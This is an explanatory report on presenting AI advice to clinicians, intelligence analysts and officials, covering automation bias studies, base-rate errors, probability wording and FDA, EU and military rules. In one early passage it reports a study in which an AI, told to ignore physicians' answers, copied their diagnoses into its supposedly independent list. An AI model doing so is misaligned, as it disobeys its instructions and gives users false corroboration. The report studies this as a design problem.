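Radiologists can defer heavily to AI advice, even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which may have encouraged trust. The study did not vary when the suggestions appeared, so it cannot show how many of these errors the radiologists would have avoided by making their own judgement first.

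These findings are compatible with the trial of 70 physicians, because its AI was very good at the test cases. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and that people who see its advice first follow 95% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, while people who judge first follow 90% and 40%. In 100 cases, people who judge first follow 2 fewer wrong recommendations but also 4.5 fewer right ones. Seeing the advice first therefore leads to a higher score, even though it makes people more deferential. Judging first is better only if following wrong advice does more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

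The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the AI had received the physician's answers first, but only 3% of the time when it had not. The AI seems to have copied the physicians, despite instructions to ignore their answers. Such a second opinion can make someone more confident without adding new evidence. The designer can avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's view, and showing the result afterwards.

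### Fewer "I don't know" answers

Sometimes the best response to a hard case is to admit uncertainty and order a test or ask a colleague. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who were asked six hard questions about visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong.

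In the first experiment, people declined 36% of questions without AI and 6% when they could ask it. In the last, the advice appeared automatically:

| Declined to answer | No AI | AI advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| No money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 10 cents gained or lost per answer | 39% | 7% |

In another of the experiments, with no money at stake, AI advice cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying people made them ask the AI less often and answer more accurately, but it did not bring back most of the "I don't know" answers.

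Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may change the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. But the threshold may have stayed the same while people's confidence rose above it. If a right answer earns ten cents and a wrong one costs ten, answering makes sense for anyone who is more than 50% sure. Someone who answers because an AI has made them 76% confident is acting consistently, but has misjudged the AI's accuracy. A warning about the AI's record on such questions might then help more than a reminder that "I don't know" is allowed.

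The participants were laypeople, and the researchers picked questions the AI would fail, so the fall in accuracy can't be generalized to ordinary use. But participants almost stopped answering "I don't know" in all five experiments, which makes that result harder to dismiss. Designers of an interface for doctors could counter this effect by making "order another test" as easy to choose as the AI's diagnosis.

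### Who is responsible

If blame makes people follow advice, changing who is responsible might change how they use it. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 physicians in China, 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw GPT-5.2's advice and reasoning, and could revise their answer if they disagreed with the advice.

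| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement (control) | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Shared equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Cues when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 4 points |

Cues at the point of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group (95% interval 4.3 to 20.7). Full responsibility made no difference. Under shared responsibility, accuracy was lower, but not significantly, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was significantly wider.

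McLaughlin and Spiess's model offers one reason why full responsibility might not help. If a physician is held responsible for every mistake, whether from following the AI or overriding it, the penalties for both errors rise together, and the physician's cut-off for choosing between the options stays the same. The penalty distorts decisions only when it is heavier for one choice than the other.

The success of the cues is harder to interpret. They may have worked by making physicians reconsider the case, so a message that never mentioned responsibility might have done as well. Physicians in the shared-responsibility group also changed their answers about as often as those who saw the cues, yet ended up 22 points less accurate. That is a large difference for groups of 24 people reading the same model's advice, and another team should repeat the experiment before hospitals rely on it. Nobody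 in the study faced a lawsuit, so the statements could not reproduce the fear of real blame. Every group judged the case before seeing the AI's advice, so the results don't show whether the advice should come before or after the physician's own judgment.

### When there is no time for a first judgement

Requiring a first judgement takes time. In the trial of 70 physicians, cases took an average of 688 seconds when the AI's advice came after the physician's own judgement and 631 seconds when it came before. The 57-second difference was not statistically significant, but it rose to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions. An extra minute matters little for a puzzling diagnosis in a clinic, but it would add forty minutes for a nurse with forty sepsis alerts, and the last patient on the list would be delayed the most.

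A rushed first judgement may also be useless. Someone who must enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may type anything to get past the form, or may make a hasty guess and then defend it. Even a careful judgement may add little if the person has no information beyond what the AI used.

US rules on medical software single out urgent work. For such work, a hospital could show warnings immediately and ask for the doctor's own judgement first only on decisions that can wait. For example, a nurse sees "High risk of sepsis" right away and takes blood, and the doctor records a view on the cause before seeing the AI's. The hospital could also run the AI in the background and interrupt the doctor only if the two disagree about something that matters. This avoids interruptions when they agree, but it won't catch errors they share, and it comes too late if the doctor would not have looked at the patient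 without a warning.

A ten-second countdown is too short for either. The crew can use its judgement only beforehand, by deciding which kinds of target the system may fire on without approval and which it must hold fire on, and by changing those settings when many friendly aircraft are flying nearby.

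## Passing AI uncertainty from analysts to decision-makers

A minister deciding how to respond to foreign interference in an election has more time than a missile crew, but usually doesn't see the AI system's output directly. An intelligence analyst combines that output with other sources, and the minister reads the analyst's assessment, which may leave out much of the system's uncertainty.

Suppose a system searches social media for networks of accounts that a foreign state secretly runs, and one of its findings passes through four stages.

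| Stage | What the reader sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | "Score 0.93, cut-off 0.80" | How rare such networks are |
| Analyst's screen | "Flagged: foreign-run network" | The score and the cut-off |
| Written assessment | "It is likely that a foreign state runs these accounts" | How often such flags are right, and perhaps any mention of AI |
| Minister's briefing | "A foreign state is trying to sway the election" | The word "likely", and the gap between running accounts and trying to sway a vote |

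Some of this loss is deliberate, because a minister has no time to study a model's test results, but the hard part is deciding which details to leave out. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) proposes reducing the detail in steps. Analysts would receive measures such as error rates, along with the origin of the training data. They would reduce these to the model's accuracy and past consistency, and then to a single "statistical confidence" rating, which would help them word the assessment.

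Some uncertainty never reaches the analyst. Hughes and colleagues warn that errors can build up when one model's output becomes another's input. Suppose one model translates posts, a second groups the accounts and a third classifies the groups. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 73% of cases (0.9³). The analyst may still see 90% on the screen, because the third model's developers tested it on correct translations and groups.

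### A "90% accurate" detector whose flags are usually wrong

The analyst has to work out how likely it is that a flag is right. Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of foreign-run networks, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it leaves 90% of the other networks unflagged. Only 1% of the networks it scans are foreign-run. This share is called the base rate. For 10,000 networks, the results are:

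| | Foreign-run | Not foreign-run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flags, or about 8%, are correct. The detector rarely flags an innocent network, but innocent networks outnumber foreign-run ones 99 to 1, so most flags are false alarms.

A report can correctly call this detector "90% accurate", since the detector classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 networks correctly. But a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. A minister who reads "a 90% accurate system has identified a foreign-run network" will probably conclude that the network is 90% likely to be foreign-run, when the true probability is 8%.

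In general,

P(real, given a flag) = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

With the same detector, the chance that a flag is right changes greatly with the base rate:

| Share of networks that are foreign-run | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 79% |
| 50% | 90% |

If the developers tested the detector on a set in which half the networks were foreign-run, they could truthfully report that 90% of its flags were right. That figure would mislead an analyst who used the detector where foreign-run networks are rare, and so would a probability calibrated on the same set.

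Hughes and colleagues say analysts should expect to see a model's precision and recall at different cut-offs. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flags that are right, which is 8% here. But the next step of their proposal could leave out the precision again. If "accuracy" means the share of all cases classified correctly, the detector scores 90%, and it could do so every month. It would then rate well for accuracy and consistency even though 11 out of 12 flags were wrong.

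Analysts rarely know the base rate exactly. If the true share of foreign-run networks could be between 0.5% and 3%, the chance that a flag is right ranges from 4% to 22%. Reporting "8%" would be too precise, but even 22% is far below 90%.

### Turning a probability into a word

US and UK analysts usually express probability in words from an official scale. The US scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The UK scale, called the Probability Yardstick, appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for analysts across the UK government. The numerical probabilities in the UK scale are approximate.

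| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

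The scale fixes what the words mean, but an analyst can still apply it to the wrong probability. On the US scale, an analyst who mistakes the detector's 90% accuracy for the chance that its flag is right will write "very likely", while one who takes the base rate into account will write "very unlikely". Both have followed the scale correctly, so the minister can't tell from the word alone whether the analyst considered the base rate.

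PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, so numbers can make them look too precise. This argument is weaker for an AI detector with measured error rates. But the analyst may still have to guess the base rate, so a range such as "4% to 22%" might be the best compromise. No single term on the US scale covers that range, which runs from "almost no chance" to "unlikely".

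Verbal bands, like colours on a display, hide differences. If "likely" covers 55% to 80%, a minister who would expel diplomats only when at least 70% sure that their government was responsible can't decide from that word alone. The problem grows when one judgement depends on another. Suppose analysts judge that a foreign state is likely to be running the accounts and that, if so, it is likely to be trying to sway the election. The chance that both are true could be as low as 30% (0.55 × 0.55), which is "unlikely", or as high as 64% (0.80 × 0.80), which is "likely".

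Allies can also misread each other. An American analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more like a reason to act.

People may not follow the official definitions when they use or read these words. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the official framework, and that analysts often wrote "likely" or "unlikely" without it. The article proposes four bands instead of seven, because people can't forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. Four bands would be easier to use but less precise, and readers would still need to know whether the writer was using them.

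*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes an experiment in which Dhami and colleagues compared probability words with visual displays for intelligence analysis. Analysts responded slightly more to differences between the words than between the displays, but they interpreted every format inconsistently. Replacing words with a coloured bar therefore seems unlikely to fix the inconsistency.

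### Likelihood and confidence

Both countries' standards separate how likely something is from how good the evidence is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. But an analyst with one untested source for an imminent attack might judge the attack likely with low confidence, because a single new report could overturn that judgement.

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers may confuse the two. For example, a reader could easily take "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is unlikely. The analyst can instead give the probability in one sentence and explain the weakness of the evidence in the next.

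UK analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. According to PHIA, the rating depends on the information available, how rigorously analysts examined it, and how complex or changeable the situation is. A supporting statement then gives the source of the remaining uncertainty, its effect and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. For the flagged network, an analyst might write: "It is highly unlikely that a foreign state runs these accounts. Our confidence is low because we do not know how common such networks are. Records of who pays for the accounts would help."

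AI developers and analysts use "confidence" differently. A model's "95% confidence" is what analysts call a likelihood, and a model can produce that figure even when nobody has tested the model on the language of the posts. An analyst who reports this as "high confidence" would tell the minister that the evidence is sound, which the figure doesn't establish.

The single rating that Hughes and colleagues propose could blur the same distinction, because it would contribute to both the probability term and the confidence statement. A detector whose flags are right 60% of the time in extensive, realistic tests supports a moderate probability with high confidence. One whose developers put the figure at 95% after a few tests in a different country supports a high probability with low confidence. Both might be rated "moderate", even though further testing would help greatly with the second detector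 and hardly at all with the first.

The failure of intelligence on Iraq's weapons did much to establish the separate confidence statement. According to the US National Intelligence University (NIU), the flawed American estimate of October 2002 used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004, Congress required evaluations of whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly, and the first version of the US standards followed in 2007. In Britain, the Butler Review of 2004 found that several key judgements had not reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them, and the government created PHIA in response.

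### An election exercise with senior officials

Hughes and colleagues' study provides the most direct evidence on how decision-makers respond to AI-based intelligence. They conducted it at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) between June 2023 and January 2024. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for ministers and senior officials, and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned it. The researchers interviewed 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, individually or in focus groups. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a fictional threat to an election, using invented outputs from a plausible AI classifier.

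The officials scrutinised the AI-based findings much more than they usually would other intelligence. They generally trusted AI more to identify events than to work out causes. They saw an AI finding as a good reason to investigate but not enough on its own to justify high-stakes action.

Distinguishing events from causes makes sense because developers can test a detector on past networks whose owners later became known, but they have few settled answers about why a state did something. In practice, the line isn't always clear. "Coordinated accounts" describes an event, while "foreign-run network" also attributes the activity to a foreign actor. If the classifier's label combines the two, an official may trust the attribution as much as the detection, even though only the detection deserves that trust.

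Officials also trusted AI-based findings more when other sources, which people could interpret, supported them. The detector shows how much such support can matter. Before the flag, the odds that a network is foreign-run are 1 to 99. The flag multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which gives 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. A second source that is also right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9 again, which raises the probability to 45%. A third such source raises it to 88%.

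The calculation works only if the sources make their mistakes independently. An informant who knows who pays for the accounts could be independent of the detector, but a second analyst who reads the same suspicious posts is much less independent. If the informant is repeating a rumour that began with the AI finding, the agreement adds no evidence. Analysts who describe a finding as "corroborated" should therefore state where the second source got its information.

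The exercise provides only limited evidence about reliance. Its 16 participants discussed one scenario together, and those with technical expertise led the conversation, so it didn't produce 16 independent judgements. Nobody saw the same findings attributed to a human analyst, and the researchers didn't score decisions as right or wrong, so the officials' caution could have been good judgement or algorithm aversion. Hughes and colleagues also note that people may behave differently when they know someone is observing them.

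### Technical detail in layers

The officials differed in how much they wanted to know. A minority asked for more on how the models had been trained and tested and where they had been used before. Another participant recalled knowing so little about AI that "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The problem extends beyond AI. Hughes and colleagues note that the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, prime minister during the pandemic, had struggled with key terms, statistics and graphs.

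They therefore recommend presenting technical information in layers. Everyone would receive an assessment that a non-technical reader can understand, and could ask for details of the system's performance and limitations, perhaps in an annex. Decision-makers could also attend a short expert briefing before a high-stakes meeting that depended on AI-based intelligence.

Layers would spare most readers a page of statistics, but if the annex is left out by default, most busy people will not read it. The official who knows least about AI is probably the least likely to ask for the detector's precision and the most likely to misread "90% accurate". Any fact that could change the decision therefore belongs in the top layer. For the flagged network, one sentence would be enough: "This finding comes from an AI system, and only about one in twelve of its flags is right."

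Participants generally agreed that most final assessments need only state that AI was used, since the analyst remains responsible for checking the system and allowing for its errors. When AI has only a minor role, such as helping to compare sources, even that statement may be a distraction. Hughes and colleagues also warn that describing a tool in detail could lead decision-makers to give it too much weight and neglect other sources.

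But "AI was used" is not very informative, because it could mean that software translated a document or that the whole judgement depends on a classifier. A reader who distrusts AI may discount a sound assessment because of a translation, and one who trusts AI may accept a weak assessment that depends on a classifier. The analyst would help the minister more by stating what the judgement would be without the AI finding. If it would be the same, the minister can ignore the AI's role, and if it would be very different, the minister knows to ask about that finding.

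### Changes since the study

The study recommended that PHIA write guidance on how to describe AI-related uncertainty and when to mention AI. It also called for training and a formal accreditation scheme for AI systems. In the UK government's April 2024 announcement of the study, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden promised to "carefully consider" the findings but did not commit the government to any of them.

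PHIA published its explanation of uncertainty and its Common Analytical Standards eleven months later, in March 2025. Neither mentions AI. In the standards, PHIA (2025) says analysts "should record" any methods they use and "may" refer to them in the assessment. An analyst who follows the standards will leave a record of the AI's role for an auditor, but can decide whether to tell the minister. PHIA does not seem to have published any guidance specifically on AI since then, though the intelligence agencies may have their own.

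The American standards haven't changed much either. Later amendments to the 2015 directive covered annual training for analysts and the role of the official who hears complaints about biased analysis. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list, still included the directive in April 2026. The directive doesn't mention AI, but it requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, which should cover an AI system that contributes to a judgement. In a separate directive on AI, ODNI referred the problem of analytic bias to these general standards.

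General standards may be enough if analysts understand what an AI system's output means, but Ellison (2026) argues in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* that many still don't. Ellison thinks analysts need to be able to ask what kind of question a tool can answer, whether its training data resemble the case at hand, and what its output represents. An analyst who asked the last two questions about the detector would soon discover the base-rate problem. The paper argues for training but doesn't measure how many analysts would make the mistake without it.

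### Untested steps

Language models make the analyst's job harder because they can write "likely" or "with high confidence" in exactly the style of an official assessment. A Cipher Brief article describes asking ChatGPT how likely Russia and Ukraine were to reach a peace deal, using the article's proposed probability bands. ChatGPT answered "Possible (30–50%)". The article suggests comparing such answers with analysts' own findings to start a debate. That may be useful, but the official-looking format doesn't make the answer calibrated.

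Dreslin and Baweja, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, concluded in July 2025 that it was still unclear how analysts interpret the uncertainty that large AI models express, or how that uncertainty affects their reliance on the models. They planned to interview analysts about uncertainty in their current work and show them several AI outputs, but had not yet begun. Interviews could reveal which displays confuse analysts, but not how often analysts would follow a wrong finding.

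The closest experimental evidence in their review comes from Schaekermann and colleagues, who tested a different design. Their AI assistant pointed out cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for the competing answers. Experts reviewed more of the contentious cases with it than with an ordinary assistant. A similar display might help an analyst who has 1,080 flags and time to check only a few, but only if the system could identify which of its flags were doubtful.

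An experiment could follow an AI finding from analysts to decision-makers. Working analysts would receive the same finding in different forms, such as a bare flag, a flag with "90% accurate", or a flag with "about one in twelve is right". They would write short assessments, and officials who saw only those assessments would choose a response. The results could show where the error enters. If analysts given the accuracy figure write "very likely", they need better information or training. If they write "very unlikely" and officials still order a response, the problem lies in the assessment's wording or in how officials read it.

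## What current rules say about presenting AI advice

Most rules on AI advice concern how accurate a system is, who is responsible for it and whether a person can intervene. Only a few address what the decision-maker sees, and they differ in legal force. The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its relevant articles do not apply yet. US guidance on medical software is a regulator's interpretation of a binding statute. The international texts on military AI are political commitments or drafts.

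### The FDA's four criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
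2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, instead of relying primarily on them.

The first two criteria concern a program's input data, and the other two concern presentation. Because of the input criteria, a program that analyzes X-rays or photographs of moles is a device, however it presents the result.

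Software that fails a criterion is a device, and may need the FDA's clearance or approval before sale. The criteria therefore give developers a reason to prefer some displays, but don't prohibit or require any particular display. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the fourth criterion in ways the guidance doesn't mention.

### Supporting judgement or directing it

Under the third criterion, the FDA accepts software that informs or influences a professional's decision but not software that replaces or directs their judgement. Software that offers a list of options, ranked or not, meets the criterion, while software that gives a specific diagnosis, treatment or directive does not.

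The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribed in *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), tested whether software showed the professional several options, regardless of whether its advice was prescriptive or descriptive. The FDA counted a risk score as a specific output, so "20% risk of sepsis" and "Start antibiotics" both failed, while a ranked list of antibiotics could pass.

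The 2026 version drops the sentence about risk scores and adds an exception. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA will use "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements, even though the software still fails the third criterion. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of FDA webinar slides, classifies a prediction of long-term cardiovascular risk this way.

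Four of the FDA's examples, all related to infection, show how the criteria work:

| Software | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists tests and treatments for adults with pneumonia symptoms, based on guidelines | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis | Offers options |
| Recommends one antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements | Fails only the third criterion |
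| Does the same, but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Device | Also fails the first criterion |
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis | Device | Gives a specific output for an urgent decision |

The law firm Covington notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". One of the FDA's examples allows software to show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but developers must choose the cut-off themselves. If a patient has a 41% chance of a strained muscle and a 39% chance of a blood clot in the lung, the software should clearly show both. The answer is less clear when the chances are 90% and 4%. A 4% chance of a clot is worth acting on if missing a clot is more than 24 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. If the model is overconfident, the software would also omit alternatives that it should have shown.

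A rule based on the form of the output is also hard to apply to chatbots, because the same language model may give a doctor five options in reply to one question and a single drug in reply to the next. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't address chatbots for clinicians.

### Two treatment lists on either side of the line

Whether a program meets the fourth criterion can depend only on how it presents its advice. The FDA describes one program that ranks cancer drugs and another that ranks treatments for depression. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), Innolitics' transcript of the current text, includes the second example. Both programs compare the patient's diagnosis and demographics with a database of clinical studies, and neither is for urgent use.

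| | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Ranked list of approved drugs | Ranked list of authorised treatments |
| Patient information used | Identified | Identified |
| Full reports of the studies | Identified for the doctor | Not available |
| Studies that best match this patient | Identified | Not identified |
| Warnings from drug labels | Provided | Not provided |
| Result | Not a device | Device |

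The developer of the depression program could probably change its regulatory classification by adding the missing information, even if the treatments and their order stayed the same.

But the criterion requires only that doctors be able to check the advice, so a link to twelve long trial reports may satisfy it even if nobody opens them. The FDA partly addresses this by recommending that developers avoid information overload, put the facts most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available. It also says that some developers may need to run usability tests.

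Much of the recommended information can go in the product's labelling instead of on the screen. This includes the software's purpose, the data it needs, how the developers built it and how well it did in clinical studies. The main exception is information about the particular patient. The FDA recommends that the output itself show relevant facts about the patient and any "knowns/unknowns", such as a missing or corrupted test result. A doctor might then see that a sepsis estimate lacks today's blood test. The guidance does not call for a confidence figure, and this is the closest it comes to recommending a display of uncertainty for each case.

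### Urgent decisions and the 2022 version

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA doesn't define how urgent is too urgent, but in its examples it treats predicting a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as too urgent, and predicting death within 90 days of a lung transplant as not.

A sepsis alert is a device under this rule whether it reads "20% risk of sepsis", "Sepsis warning" or "Start antibiotics", so the guidance gives its developer no reason to prefer one wording. The FDA could still examine the display when it reviews the device, but the guidance doesn't cover the requirements for that review.

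The main changes since 2022 that affect presentation are these:

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce if it is the only appropriate option |
| Risk score | Fails the third criterion | No general statement; the FDA does not intend to enforce in some examples |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the third and fourth criteria | Fail the fourth |
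| Explanation of the method | Summary of the logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, in detail that suits the user |
| Automation bias | More likely with a single answer and with urgency | More likely with urgency |

In 2022, the FDA argued that people are more likely to accept a single answer than to choose uncritically from a list. It has now dropped that argument. There is also some reason to doubt it, because the radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses often repeated the first one.

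The FDA still argues that urgency makes automation bias more likely. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary from the law firm Cooley, objects that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with only one article, from 2004, and that physicians make urgent decisions all the time. The article's age is a weak objection, because people also used automation more under time pressure in the simulation of missile planning. Cooley's other point is stronger, because doctors have to make urgent decisions with or without software. Their decisions with software should therefore be compared with those they would make unaided.

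The FDA issued its first 2026 text on January 6 and replaced it on January 29. According to the revision history in Innolitics' transcript, the second version only removed leftover references to time-critical decisions, to match the change already made on January 6. The urgency rule's place under the fourth criterion still matters because enforcement discretion covers software that fails only the third. Software that gives a single recommendation for an urgent decision fails both criteria, so it does not qualify.

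### Interpretable output under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many in medicine, policing and emergency services. It does not cover systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to targeting software or an intelligence agency's detector of foreign-run accounts.

Two of its articles come closest to regulating displays, and the European Commission's *Article 13* and *Article 14* give their current text. Under Article 13, the provider (usually the company that develops the system) must make it transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover, among other things:

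- the system's accuracy, the metrics behind that figure, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it
- its performance for particular groups of people, when appropriate
- any features that help to explain its output
- the information that deployers need to interpret the output, where applicable.

If an X-ray model does worse on images from portable scanners, Article 13 of the EU AI Act would require the provider to disclose this in the instructions it gives the hospital. But Article 13 doesn't require the disclosure to appear beside each prediction, so a nurse could see only a red banner while the error rates are in a manual.

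The article also doesn't specify which measure of accuracy to report. The provider of a system like the detector of foreign-run networks could report 90% accuracy and leave out the share of its flags that are right. The duty to help deployers interpret the output might require that figure too, but a regulator or court would have to decide.

### Automation bias under the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems, including their "human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

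- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The duty on automation bias is to make people aware of it, not to reduce it. A training session or a line of text might satisfy the wording even if people kept following wrong advice just as often. Awareness cannot help much when people follow advice to avoid blame or effort. The article that sets this duty also doesn't mention the opposite error, algorithm aversion, though someone who rejects sound advice may have failed to interpret it correctly. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how difficult the duty is to enforce and how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers.

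Article 14 requires that people be able to override the AI's advice, but not that overriding it be as easy as accepting it. An antibiotic order that the system ticks in advance seems to comply as long as the doctor can untick it. A regulator could object that oversight isn't "effective" if overriding takes ten clicks, but the article contains no test for how easy overriding must be.

Its most specific requirement concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer must not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The article does not specify whether the two people see the system's ranking and scores. If both see the same face ranked first with a score of 98, they may make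 the same mistake.

### When the EU rules apply

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as classifying emergency calls | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

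The first group's original deadline was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the difficulties partly to delays in preparing technical standards. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law, and the standards could turn a phrase like "correctly interpret" into something a designer can test. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

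The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed moving these devices to a different section of the AI Act's list of products. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes the proposal as an attempt to make compliance easier.

Article 4, which already applies, originally required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the 2026 amendment, they must only take measures to support staff in developing that knowledge. This duty concerns training and does not cover how AI advice is displayed.

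### US rules on health records

Clinicians often see AI advice inside a patient's electronic record. In a 2024 rule called HTI-1, the US government's health IT office required developers of certified record systems to provide plain-language information about the predictive tools they supply. The information includes the tool's intended use, uses to avoid, how well it performed in tests, and whether its output is a prediction, a classification or a recommendation.

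The last item resembles the distinction between describing a risk and recommending an action, but the rule only requires developers to disclose which kind of output the tool gives. Like the instructions under Article 13, this information describes the tool in general, not its prediction for one patient. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements, so developers should check whether they still apply.

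### Military directives and declarations

Military policies rarely go beyond general requirements for an interface. The 2023 version of the US directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires interfaces to be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The first two requirements are relevant to the Patriot crews' confusing displays. But the directive governs weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only suggests targets to an officer.

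One principle of the UK's 2022 defence AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, is that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must explicitly build in ways to achieve this. This makes understanding a matter of design as well as training, but the policy doesn't specify whether designers should use a confidence figure, a written explanation or something else.

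The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is a non-binding set of commitments that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should reduce automation bias by teaching the limits of military AI to the people who use it or approve its use. Such training may help, but it doesn't change how the AI's advice is presented.

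UN negotiators have considered broader wording in a draft from May 2025, which called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Such measures could include changes to a display, and detecting the bias would require someone to record when operators follow wrong advice. But the draft was for talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, so it probably wouldn't cover an officer who approves each strike from a list. States continued to negotiate after May 2025, so the wording may have changed.

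### What is left to designers

The table sets the display choices against the rules. "Open" means that the provisions described above leave the choice to the designer.

| Display choice | FDA guidance | EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Military texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend or describe | Open, but a list has an easier route than a single output | Open | Open |
| Confidence in each case | No figure; missing data should appear | Open | Open |
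| Test results | In the software or its labelling | In the instructions | Open |
| Order of a list | Open, but the doctor must be able to see the basis for a ranking | Open | Open |
| Explanation | The basis for the advice | Help with interpreting the output | Interfaces or outputs that people can understand (US, UK) |
| Default option | Open | Must allow an override | Clear on and off procedures (US) |
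| Advice before or after a first judgement | Open | Open | Open |
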